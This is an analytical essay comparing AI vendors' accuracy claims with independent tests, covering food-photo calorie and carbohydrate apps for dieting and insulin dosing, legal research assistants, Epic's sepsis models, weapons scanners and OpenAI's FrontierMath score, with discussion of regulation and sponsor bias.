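This is probably a bad case, since the NIH meals were large and some came from a ketogenic diet. His deficit disappears once the app misses 20% of what he eats, because he then eats 2,500 kcal when it shows 2,000. Li's general AI models ranged from roughly 20% too low to 5% too high on the food served, so with one of those he might lose no weight, or lose it slightly faster than planned. Even an app that was always 10% too low, which its maker might fairly call 90% accurate, would remove 222 kcal of his 500 kcal deficit.

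The best reply is that he owns a bathroom scale. Let $A$ be the energy he logs each day, $H$ the energy the log misses and $B$ the energy he burns. At 7,700 kcal per kilogram of body fat,

$$\text{weekly weight change in kg} \approx \frac{7\,(A + H - B)}{7700}$$

If $H$ stays the same, he doesn't need to know its value. When his weight doesn't fall, he lowers his target, and every kilocalorie he takes off $A$ also comes off his real intake. If the app misses a fixed percentage instead of a fixed amount, the correction works faster. With an app that is 30% too low, cutting 350 kcal from the log cuts his real intake by 500. The same procedure corrects a wrong value of $B$, which the app can only estimate from data such as his age, height and weight. I think this argument is mostly right, and it means that a consistently wrong app can work nearly as well as an accurate one for a patient dieter.

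But it takes time to detect the app's error by weighing yourself. Water and undigested food can change a person's weight by a kilogram from one day to the next, so a loss of 0.45 kg a week may take two or three weeks to show. Dugas and colleagues note that people's use of calorie-counting apps often drops after only three to five weeks. Many users would therefore give up at about the time they could have used their weight to correct for the app's error.

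$H$ also changes with the food. If the app misses oil, someone who swaps rice for fried vegetables could log fewer calories while eating just as many. The user also has to suspect that the app is wrong. A dieter who believes the count is 90% accurate has reason to blame a slow metabolism or conclude that counting calories doesn't work.

Trials could show whether the error matters in practice. Dugas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 12 randomised trials in which people using phone apps lost significantly more weight than control groups. That supports apps in general, not photo logging in particular, and an app can help through features unrelated to the calorie count, such as reminders and goals. A randomised comparison of photo and manual logging would test the developers' argument more directly if it measured weight as well as how long people kept logging.

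The error can do more harm to people with eating disorders, because an overestimate can hide undereating, as it did for the two patients with anorexia. If calorie counting itself makes eating disorders worse, an accurate count might do as much damage as a wrong one. Dugas and colleagues excluded studies of people with eating disorders, so their fairly encouraging review doesn't cover the users an app could harm most.

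### Setting an insulin dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they have to supply it themselves. Before a meal, many of them estimate its carbohydrate content $C$ in grams and divide by a personal ratio $R$, the number of grams that one unit of insulin covers:

$$\text{dose} = \frac{C}{R} \qquad\qquad \text{error in dose} = \frac{\text{error in } C}{R}$$

If people with diabetes take too little insulin, their blood glucose stays high for hours. If they take too much, it can fall dangerously low (hypoglycaemia), which causes confusion and, in severe cases, unconsciousness or death. In *Comparative accuracy of automated carbohydrate estimation using NutriDish and ChatGPT-5*, Lian, Lian and colleagues (2026) give the usual rule of thumb that carbohydrate errors within 10 g have little effect, while errors of about 20 g can matter a lot.

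In *OmniFood-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models on nutrition, GPT-5.1 estimated about 30 g of carbohydrate in a plate of sweet and sour pork that held more than 80 g. The estimate included the batter and fruit but not the sugar in the clear glaze. A patient who takes one unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate and dosed by that estimate would take 5 units too few. Overestimates are more urgent. If an app overestimated a meal by 20 g, the same patient would take 2 units too many. If each unit lowers the patient's glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, a patient who should have ended up at 7 mmol/L would be heading for 2, far below the 3.9 at which hypoglycaemia begins.

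Patients already make errors like these without any app. Baumgartner, Kuhn and colleagues measured these errors in *Carbohydrate Estimation Accuracy of Two Commercially Available Smartphone Applications* (2024). The hospital kitchen in Bern cooked 26 everyday meals, and the researchers weighed out three sizes of each, making 78 plates that averaged 29 g of carbohydrate. Fifty-three people with type 1 diabetes each estimated the carbohydrate in six plates by eye. They then used SNAQ, which measures the food's volume with the phone's depth sensor, on three of their plates and Calorie Mama, which suggests a standard portion for the user to adjust, on the other three.

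| | Patients by eye | Calorie Mama | SNAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 21.0 g (71.0%) | 24.0 g (81.2%) | 13.1 g (44.3%) |
| Bias | +15.7 g | +13.6 g | −1.8 g |
| Limits of agreement | −73 to +104 g | −92 to +119 g | −52 to +49 g |
| Estimates more than 10 g off | 45.0% | 60.4% | 37.7% |
| Mean absolute error in insulin, at 1 unit per 10 g (illustration) | 2.1 units | 2.4 units | 1.3 units |

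SNAQ did better than the patients (p = 0.017; the abstract gives P > .05, which must be a slip). This is the strongest result in the developers' favour, since it compares an app with what its users would otherwise do. One of the senior researchers, Lia Bally, consulted for SNAQ, though the company had no influence on the study.

The 44% error looks terrible partly because the meals were small. Baumgartner and colleagues cite an earlier test of the app Foodvisor, in which the average error was 13.9 g on meals averaging 94 g, or about 15%. That is about a third of SNAQ's percentage error, but the two errors would change an insulin dose by practically the same amount. A company that wants people to dose by its app should therefore publish its error in grams. The choice of meals also matters. An earlier study by members of the same group found a carbohydrate error of 14.8% for SNAQ, but it used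 simpler meals and had researchers correct any food the app misidentified.

Baumgartner and colleagues also point out that a steady error may do less harm than an erratic one, as with the bathroom scale. If a patient always overestimates carbohydrates by half, a doctor can set the ratio at 15 g per unit where 10 would otherwise be right, and the doses come out correct. SNAQ looked less impressive on consistency, because 77% of the patients were more consistent than the app, although the average difference wasn't significant. If the patient with the ratio of 15 switches to a perfectly accurate app and keeps the old ratio, every dose will be a third too small.

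### Newer AI models and carbohydrates

General AI models estimate carbohydrates well when the food has already been weighed. *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting* (Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from late 2025 on 124 written meal descriptions with exact quantities, such as 80 g of whole wheat pasta with 10 g of olive oil. It compared their estimates with values that two paediatric diabetologists and a nutritionist had worked out from food tables. The mean absolute errors were 2.7 g for ChatGPT-5, 4.8 g for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 5.5 g for DeepSeek R1 and 6.0 g for Claude 4 Sonnet. Only ChatGPT passed the equivalence test, which had a margin of 5%.

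The overall averages don't show how the models did on the meals that matter most for dosing. On the 24 meals with more than 50 g of carbohydrate, ChatGPT's average error was still only 4.0 g, but Claude's was 18.5 g, or nearly 2 units of insulin at one unit per 10 g. Gemini and DeepSeek were each more than 10 g off on 29% of these meals, and Claude on 46%. Newer models have since replaced all four. The larger limitation is that a person who has weighed 80 g of pasta has already done the hard part and could work out the carbohydrate from the packet.

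Lian and colleagues bought or cooked 150 foods in Singapore, weighed them, and photographed them to test ChatGPT-5 and NutriDish, an app built for people who inject insulin. NutriDish was off by 5.9 g on average and came within 10 g for 81% of the foods, compared with 8.7 g and 69% for ChatGPT-5. The comparison is a little unfair to ChatGPT, which got a one-sentence request, while NutriDish's photos followed a protocol with two camera angles and an object of known size.

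NutriDish's own figure also makes the app look more accurate than it is. Of the 150 items, 44 were packaged foods photographed with their nutrition labels but with the carbohydrate values out of view, and the app was off by an average of only 2.7 g on those. Without them, its average error rises to about 7.2 g. On meals with several components the average error was 8.6 g, and 35% of the estimates were more than 10 g off, so a patient who ate three such meals a day could expect about one error of that size daily. Lian and colleagues also left out soups, drinks and dishes mixed with sauce because they are hard to judge by eye, but these make up a good deal of what people in Singapore eat.

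They call the app "clinically viable", although they measured neither doses nor blood glucose. This matters because NutriDish feeds its estimate straight into an insulin calculator. In *A Hybrid CNN–MLLM Architecture for Image-Based Nutrition Estimation*, Velombe, Bayraktar and colleagues (2026) built a research prototype that, for safety, requires the user to confirm or correct the food and the portion before any insulin advice appears. That step should catch wrong food names, but I expect it to catch fewer wrong portions, since the Openfit users described earlier corrected names well and amounts badly.

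General models can also give different answers for the same meal. Wang, Lane and Waki (2026), in *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, photographed 20 meals twice, changing either the camera angle or the arrangement of the dishes, and sent each photo 60 times to GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. Answers differed between the two photos of a meal and between repeated requests with the same photo. GPT-5.1 was less consistent than the older GPT-4o, mainly because its answers changed more with the angle and arrangement. The researchers suggest combining the answers from several photos, though they note that this is more work for the user.

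*I asked AI to count my carbs 27000 times*, a post on the diabetes technology blog Diabettech, converts such errors into insulin doses. With GPT-5.4, 37% of the answers would have put the dose off by more than 2 units, compared with 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and none for one of the other two models. All four models overestimated carbohydrate on average, which is the dangerous direction. This was a blogger's experiment, not a clinical study, but the gap between models is so large that a patient can learn almost nothing about an app's safety from the fact that it uses AI.

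### A trial where the benefit didn't come from accuracy

The best evidence that a food-photo app can improve health comes from a randomised trial of SNAQ, also run in Bern. Piazza, Laesser and colleagues (2025), in *App-based automated meal analysis in adults with type 1 diabetes*, recruited 44 adults who wore automated insulin pumps. These pumps use a glucose sensor to adjust insulin between meals, but the wearer still has to enter the carbohydrate at each meal. For three weeks, half used SNAQ to help with that entry and the other half carried on as usual.

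The researchers measured time in range, the share of the day when a person's glucose is between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L (70 to 180 mg/dL). It started at about 75% in both groups, then rose by 3.9 points with SNAQ and fell by 2.4 points without it. After adjustment for the starting values, the difference was 6.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 10.3), or about an hour and a half more per day in the healthy range. Time with glucose too low didn't change. The true benefit may be smaller, because the participants knew which group they were in and more than a third of the gap came from the control group getting worse.

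SNAQ's accuracy probably doesn't explain the improvement. Participants entered the app's figure in only 19% of cases and a lower one in 47%. Glucose after the meal didn't depend significantly on how far above or below the app's estimate their figure was. The total carbohydrate they entered and the insulin they used didn't differ significantly between the groups either. Piazza and colleagues think the app helped by making people stop and think about the meal. The benefit disappeared when participants stopped using it, and they hadn't become better at estimating carbohydrate. Only five of 39 opened SNAQ during a further three weeks when they could use it as they liked.

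This result supports Norris's claim that accuracy isn't the most important thing. But the participants had lived with diabetes for an average of 22 years, they overrode the app four times out of five, and their pumps could reduce the effect of any remaining errors. The result is weak evidence about a newly diagnosed patient who injects insulin by hand and trusts the app's number. Telling that patient the app is 90% accurate would discourage them from second-guessing it as the participants did.

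### Where a wellness app becomes a medical device

US law exempts software from medical device rules if its maker intends it to encourage a healthy lifestyle and it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) updated *General Wellness* (2026), its non-binding guidance on the limits of that exemption. One example fits the food-photo apps almost exactly. The FDA says that software that records what people eat to help them manage their weight is not a device, even if the maker adds that a healthy weight can help people live well with type 2 diabetes. In a similar example about exercise logging, the agency acknowledges that the record may be inaccurate but doesn't think this calls for regulation. It also warns that coverage by the policy doesn't show that a product is safe or effective.

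A product falls outside this category if its maker intends people to use its output for treatment decisions, such as medication dosing, the FDA's example. A claim of "clinical accuracy" also excludes it, though a claim of "90% accurate" presumably doesn't.

Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026) explains that the formal definition of a general wellness device stayed the same, but the new version gives companies more leeway. For instance, a wristband may now show blood pressure as a wellness feature if its maker has validated the values. The FDA sets no such condition for calorie or carbohydrate counts. Carbohydrate grams are exempt because they aren't a measurement of the body, yet patients use them to dose insulin every day.

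Tidepool Loop, by contrast, is an app that adjusts insulin delivery automatically. The FDA cleared it in January 2023 for people aged six and over, by prescription only, according to ACP Diabetes Monthly's *FDA clears marketing of mobile app for automated insulin dosing* (2023).

The European Union makes a similar distinction. Under its 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if the maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as monitoring or treating a disease, but not if it is meant for lifestyle and well-being. Software that supplies information for treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it before it goes on sale. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, as a wrong insulin dose could.

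Both systems classify a product mainly by its maker's intended use. If a user with diabetes relies on an ordinary calorie app's carbohydrate figure to decide how much insulin to inject, the app is still a wellness product. A person can do the same with a general chatbot, whose maker may never have mentioned food.

Some tools link food photos even more closely to insulin dosing. Gluroo's App Store listing advertises carbohydrate estimates from "a quick photo" in an app that also logs insulin doses. According to NS10BE's *FAQ AID Systems*, its photo app CarbCam passes carbohydrate, fat and protein figures to open-source programs that control insulin pumps. On iPhones, the dose calculator can use these figures only if users build a patched version of the program themselves. Diabettech's *Bolt AI into your loop* (2026) warns that people who add AI to such systems may have become medical device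 manufacturers without realising it. According to the post, the clinical risk is much the same whether users copy the number by hand or the software transfers it, but the legal position differs.

### Should the evidence rise with the stakes?

In principle, the FTC already asks for more proof when a false claim would do more harm, and the FDA does so when software guides treatment. That seems right to me for food-photo apps too. A dieter can correct a steady error with a scale, so testing a weight-loss app on photos of weighed meals and publishing the bias would be enough. An app for insulin dosing needs its carbohydrate error measured in grams when people with diabetes use it on large and saucy meals, and then a trial that tracks their glucose.

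One objection is that demanding too much of these apps would keep a useful tool from patients whose own guesses are off by 71%. The Bern canteen test is a good reason to let them use SNAQ, but not Calorie Mama, which did no better than the patients. Nobody could have told the two apps apart without testing them.

It is also unclear what to do about apps that aren't marketed for insulin dosing. Their makers can't prevent people from using them that way, and requiring all of these apps to meet a medical standard would be excessive. But makers can easily foresee that some people with diabetes will dose by a carbohydrate figure if an app displays one. I think they should at least show how many grams off that figure tends to be and warn against dosing by it.

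For now the warning mostly comes from clinicians. Tim Street, a patient representative on the committee of the UK's Diabetes Technology Network, wrote a statement that asks clinicians to warn people against relying on AI to adjust insulin. It also recommends giving the AI specific data such as food weights.

Nobody knows how often a wellness app has contributed to a wrong dose. US medical device makers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their products, but the FDA doesn't intend to check whether low-risk wellness products comply. A patient who ends up in hospital after trusting an app's estimate may well blame their own carbohydrate counting, so a lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that the apps are harmless.

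## Does the same gap appear in other AI products?

Food-photo apps have a limitation that most AI products don't, because a photo doesn't contain all the information needed to estimate calories. A legal research assistant can search a whole law library, and a hospital's sepsis alert uses the patient's own record. Independent tests have still contradicted several of the accuracy figures given by the makers of such products. But the tests supported one important figure, and some of the contradictions are smaller than they first appear.

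### "Hallucination-free" legal research

General chatbots sometimes invent court cases, and courts have punished lawyers for citing them. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the United States, sell AI assistants meant to avoid inventing cases. Each assistant retrieves documents from its company's legal database, then uses a language model to write an answer based on them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Mike Dahn, head of product management for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service, said that retrieving documents first cuts hallucinations "to nearly zero".

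In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 legal questions to AI legal research tools and checked the answers by hand. They registered the questions in advance so that they couldn't later favour ones the tools got wrong. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support it. LexisNexis's assistant answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on 33%. The rest were refusals or answers without proper sources. Both tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database.

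LexisNexis replied that the researchers had used a wider definition of hallucination than its own, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). The company had promised that every linked citation leads to a real document. A tool can meet that standard while citing a real case for a point it doesn't support. When Magesh and colleagues asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the assistant linked to a real case that another judge had decided. The "hallucination-free" claim may therefore be true in the company's sense, but few lawyers would read it that way. LexisNexis also pointed out that it had released a new version since the test.

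Thomson Reuters at first objected, correctly, that the researchers had tested the wrong product. The first version of the study covered a more limited tool that draws on how-to guides, because the company had refused three requests for access to Westlaw's assistant. The company then granted access, and Westlaw's assistant hallucinated nearly twice as often as the limited tool, though it also answered many more of the questions.

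Thomson Reuters then published a reply by Dahn. The company had tested the assistant on hundreds of real research questions and found it about 90% accurate. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study included types of questions customers rarely ask.

That could explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. Of the 202 questions, 52 either rested on a false premise or asked for a simple fact, such as who wrote an opinion. The assistant hallucinated about a third of its answers, or about 67. If those 52 questions are the rare types and it hallucinated on all of them, about 15 of the other 150 answers (10%) would still be hallucinated. That fits Dahn's figure only if refusals and unsourced answers count as accurate.

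The scoring also penalised long answers, since one false statement failed the whole answer. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and LexisNexis's 219, according to LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). If LexisNexis's assistant had written 350-word answers with the same error rate per word, about 26% of them would have contained an error. Length could therefore account for roughly half the difference between the two products.

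The percentages are out of date, because both companies have released new assistants since the study, as LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes. In October 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI published a blind test on about 200 research questions, described in LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). ChatGPT and three specialised legal tools were 79% to 81% accurate, against 71% for lawyers working without AI. But Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, whose claims had started the dispute, didn't take part, and a third large vendor, vLex, withdrew before publication.

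Errors that the narrow definition leaves out still reach the courts. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, to draft his briefs. Every case he cited was real, but three quotations appeared nowhere in the sources, and the briefs misrepresented two of the cases. CoCounsel's original maker, which Thomson Reuters later bought, had promised in 2023 that the product "does not make up facts". This one incident can't establish an error rate, and the lawyer admitted that he hadn't checked the draft properly.

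### A sepsis alert that failed and then passed

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic health records, sells hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

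Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies with more than 900,000 patients and got 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside figures from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin flip, to 0.83.

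One likely reason for the gap is that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model can score well in a test by flagging patients the doctors have already noticed.

Epic responded to the criticism by releasing a new model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, all close to or above Epic's range. The old version, which the hospitals kept running in the background, scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients.

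All four health systems had tuned the model to their own patients before using it, which probably helped a lot. Food-weight models also improved when researchers trained them on photos from the new setting. Wong and colleagues couldn't test the hospital model without tuning, so a hospital that doesn't tune it may not get the same result.

But an accurate claim doesn't make the product a good alarm. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients didn't have sepsis. Epic also advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that window. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there instead of 60%.

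The AUROC depends on whether researchers judge each hospital stay once or judge every score the model produces during the stay. At Emory Healthcare in Georgia, the first method gave 0.90 and the second gave 0.76, so a vendor could truthfully quote either figure.

By August 2025, organisations with 731 hospitals used the new model, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations still used the old one.

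### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, it advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is also 0.001%.

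In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation had found Pieces' advertised figures "likely inaccurate", but published no alternative error rate. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* reported that Pieces disputed the announcement. The company paid nothing but accepted several obligations, according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024). This case is weak evidence of a gap because there is no outside measurement to compare with the company's figures.

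If the figure means one severe error per 100,000 summaries, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to have 95% confidence in it. At three minutes each, that would take 15,000 hours. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, enough for such a check, but a hospital would have found it almost impossible to verify the claim.

### Weapons scanners in schools

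Evolv sells AI scanners for the entrances of schools, hospitals and stadiums. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that its scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

Any detector has a trade-off between catching more weapons and raising fewer false alarms. Evolv could have made either half of its claim nearly true by changing the setting, but the school couldn't get both at once. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate at the same setting.

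NCS⁴, a sports-security centre, tested Evolv's scanner, and Evolv presented the test as the work of a "fully independent" third party. The security-industry publication IPVM obtained emails showing that Evolv's executives had influenced the test criteria, edited drafts of the report and asked for some results to be removed. The public version contained only favourable averages. In the full results, the scanner missed 8% of very small pistols.

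The BBC reported that Evolv settled with the FTC in late 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. The proposed settlement would bar the company from making unsupported claims. New York had tried the scanners in its subway that year. The Legal Aid Society called the trial "objectively a failure" because of the many false alarms, according to StateScoop.

### OpenAI's score in mathematics

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which most rivals scored about 2%, according to *OpenAI's o3* (TechRepublic). In April 2025, Epoch AI, the research institute that built the benchmark, tested the version that customers could use, and it scored about 10%.

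Both figures were probably correct. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had attributed the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used far more computing power per problem. After Epoch's test, an OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released version for everyday use and speed, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25 percent independent test says try 10* (2025). OpenAI had also published a lower score in December that agreed with Epoch's, but Chen gave the higher one when he presented the model.

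*Nobody's Perfect* also quotes Epoch's explanation that OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. If the larger set included the smaller one, this can't explain the whole gap. A quarter of 180 is 45 problems, and 45 correct answers out of 290 would be 15.5%, still above Epoch's result. In that case, the rest of the gap must come from the model, its computing budget or the software around it.

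Epoch isn't fully independent of OpenAI, which commissioned and paid for 300 of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch still published a result that embarrassed OpenAI. OpenAI has since replaced o3 several times, and Epoch has revised the problem set, so the dispute is now mainly useful as an example.

### Five causes of the gap

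The table sorts the gaps by cause and pairs each cause with an example from food or carbohydrate estimation.

| Cause | Other AI products | Food-photo apps |
|---|---|---|
| Different population | Epic's first sepsis model in new hospitals | A model trained on cafeteria plates, used on other people's photos |
| Easier test set | Workado's AI-text detector, tested on academic writing and sold for marketing copy | SNAQ's carbohydrate error of 15% on simple meals and 44% on canteen meals |
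| Different measure under the same word | "Hallucination-free" citations | "90% accurate" |
| Changed product | OpenAI's o3 | SnapCalorie, which no longer uses the model it published |
| No known test | Pieces' error rate | Cal AI's 90% |

Some gaps have more than one cause. Workado's figure also came from a different population. It can be hard to tell whether a company's own test was too easy or an independent one was too hard. Thomson Reuters could settle this for its own product by publishing its customers' questions and the graded answers.

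When the advertised figure comes from a different version of the product or a different definition of accuracy, a clearer advertisement would remove most of the problem. OpenAI could have said in the same sentence that customers would get a cheaper version with a lower score. A difference in population takes more work to address, because someone has to test the product again in each new setting. When there is no test, customers have no measured figure to compare with the advertised one and can't work out which of the other causes might apply.

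Food-photo apps show all five causes, but not all in the same app. For Cal AI, the main ones are the missing test and the undefined measure. Epic could close its gap by redesigning the model and tuning it on hospital records, but tuning would not enable a food-photo app to detect hidden oil in a restaurant meal.

Evolv's case adds a cause that the table leaves out, which is that the maker influenced what the outside testers reported.

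### How often do such claims fail?

These few cases are not enough to tell how common the gap is. Researchers tend to test products whose claims look doubtful, journalists report failures and rarely cover products that perform as advertised, and regulators act only when they suspect deception. The bias can also run in the other direction, because companies that expect a bad result can refuse access, as Thomson Reuters did at first.

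A less selective sample would include every product in some group, whether or not anyone had complained about it. The review by Patel and colleagues comes closest, since they looked for all outside tests of Epic's prediction models published between January 2018 and August 2025. They found 22 studies, and six models have a figure from Epic to compare with the outside results.

| Epic model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Outside AUROC |
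|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Death, to prompt talks about end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |

Two of Epic's six figures almost exactly matched the outside results, one was slightly too high, and three were much too high. No outside result in the review was better than Epic's own. The review doesn't cover the new sepsis model, which would have been an exception.

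Part of the shortfall comes from the choice of patients. Two of the three outside studies of the end-of-life model covered only people with cancer, and ranking patients by risk is harder when most are seriously ill. The third study covered adults aged 65 or over, and the model scored 0.82, about halfway between Epic's figure and the pooled one.

Even this isn't a failure rate for AI claims, because it covers one company and only the models that somebody chose to test. Epic's customers can also check its figures unusually easily because hospitals record what happens to their patients, whereas a school can't count the knives that its scanner missed.

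## Who should produce the evidence?

A food-photo app's maker, a university, a public body or a hired tester could each produce an accuracy figure. All four have done good work on some product, but each tends to go wrong in its own way.

### The maker, and the effect of who pays

The maker is the natural first candidate to produce the evidence. It knows which model and food database each version uses, can test a new version on weighed meals before release, and has its customers' photos, which outsiders don't have. A maker's own figure can also be accurate. For example, outside researchers got results close to or above the range Epic had given for its second sepsis model.

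But the maker also chooses the meals, the reference method and the formula, and decides whether anyone sees the result. Researchers have measured how much this matters in fields with far more studies. *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared evaluations of school programmes collected by the US government's What Works Clearinghouse. The average benefit to pupils was more than 50% larger when a programme's developer had run or commissioned the evaluation than when an independent team had. Wolf and colleagues checked whether developers had better programmes and concluded that this didn't explain the gap.

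Medicine shows a similar pattern. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results. If half of the independent studies favoured a product, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies were no worse on most of the usual quality checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to groups, and they were better at concealing who got which treatment, so readers can't detect the effect by looking for sloppy work. Much of it probably comes from the sponsor's choices about what to compare the product with and what to publish.

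Comparisons between rivals are especially vulnerable to sponsor bias. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) found that the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug in 90% of the company-sponsored trials they reviewed that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. The drugs can't all have been better than each other. SnapCalorie therefore shouldn't run the comparison with rivals that its "most accurate" claim needs.

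These figures don't transfer directly to calorie apps, because they concern whether a treatment or teaching method works, not how far a measurement is off. An app's error compared with weighed food leaves less room for interpretation. But drug companies have to register many of their trials in advance, while app makers can run ten tests and report only one.

### Who ran the food-app studies

Several of the most informative studies had a link to a maker.

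| Study | Who ran it | Link to a maker |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition5k | Google researchers | One of them later co-founded SnapCalorie |
| NIH test of four apps | US government researchers | None known |
| Zurich study of SNAQ in women with obesity | University Hospital Zurich, with other hospitals and universities | None in the authors' listed affiliations |
| Bern test of SNAQ and Calorie Mama | Hospital and university researchers | A senior researcher had consulted for SNAQ, which had no influence on the study |
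| FoodLog Athl in Japanese students | University researchers | Two of them developed the app |
| NutriDish in Singapore | Tan Tock Seng Hospital and two universities | None in the authors' listed affiliations; the company Buzud makes the app |
| Eight general models on the Perth meals | Xiaomeng Li | Li's nutrition software company paid |

Authors' affiliations are weaker evidence of a study's independence than a funding statement, since a company can pay for a hospital's study without employing anyone who works on it.

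The results in the table don't sort neatly by who produced or paid for them. FoodLog Athl's developers reported an error of only 9% in average energy intake, but a company paid for the study in which most current models failed a test of single days. With such different meals and reference methods, the seven studies are too few and too varied to detect a sponsorship effect of the size that Lundh and colleagues found. Li's study suggests that whether outsiders can redo an analysis matters more than who paid for it, and Li's published code and answers let them do so.

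### Universities are independent but slow

University researchers can test the people and meals that a maker might prefer to avoid. The Zurich group, for example, tested SNAQ in a week-long study of women with obesity, with doubly labelled water as the reference. A calorie app company seems very unlikely to choose such a study to launch its product.

Academic testing is slow. Lian and colleagues photographed their Singapore meals in July and August 2025 and published 13 months later, in late September 2026. The Zurich study was published after a delay of more than three years. Academic teams can also test only the apps that developers make available to them. The Singapore researchers wanted to compare NutriDish with SNAQ and GoCARB, an app developed at the University of Bern, but neither could be downloaded in their region.

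Some of the work is also hard to repeat. The Singapore team uploaded each photo once to ChatGPT's website with the memory function on, so earlier conversations could have influenced the answers. Nobody else could reproduce those conditions exactly, even if OpenAI still offered the same model. Journal editors also have little interest in papers that repeat an earlier test on a newer version of an app, so universities are poorly suited to routine retesting.

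Researchers are better placed to design a test. Serra and colleagues want professional societies to coordinate the benchmark for nutrition apps, working with the bodies that write digital-health standards. They name the European federation of dietitians' associations, the American Society for Nutrition and the International Union of Nutritional Sciences.

### Public photos and the temptation to train on them

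Public sets of weighed meals such as ACETADA let anyone check a company's result cheaply. But a company can also train its model on the photos and then report a high accuracy that customers won't get with their own meals.

The NutriDish study shows how a test can overstate an app's accuracy, without any cheating, when it includes foods the app already knows. Half of the app's carbohydrate estimates for packaged foods were within 0.1 g of the truth, while the median error for foods on a plate was 7 g. The carbohydrate values on the labels were out of view, so Lian and colleagues suspect that the app had trained on common packaged products. Recognising those products helps people who eat them, but it doesn't help the app estimate the carbohydrates in a plate of noodles. A maker could raise its app's average score considerably by adding more packaged foods to the test.

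Training on the test may be less common than people fear. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new version of the image-recognition benchmark's test set ten years after its launch. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photos but kept nearly the same ranking, and the researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder photos, not to years of tuning on the old ones. The models Li tested in October 2026 did barely better on ACETADA, a food dataset, than models from 2024 and 2025, which suggests that nobody had gained much by training on it. But the makers of those models weren't selling calorie counts, and a company that sells a calorie-counting subscription has more reason to train on the test.

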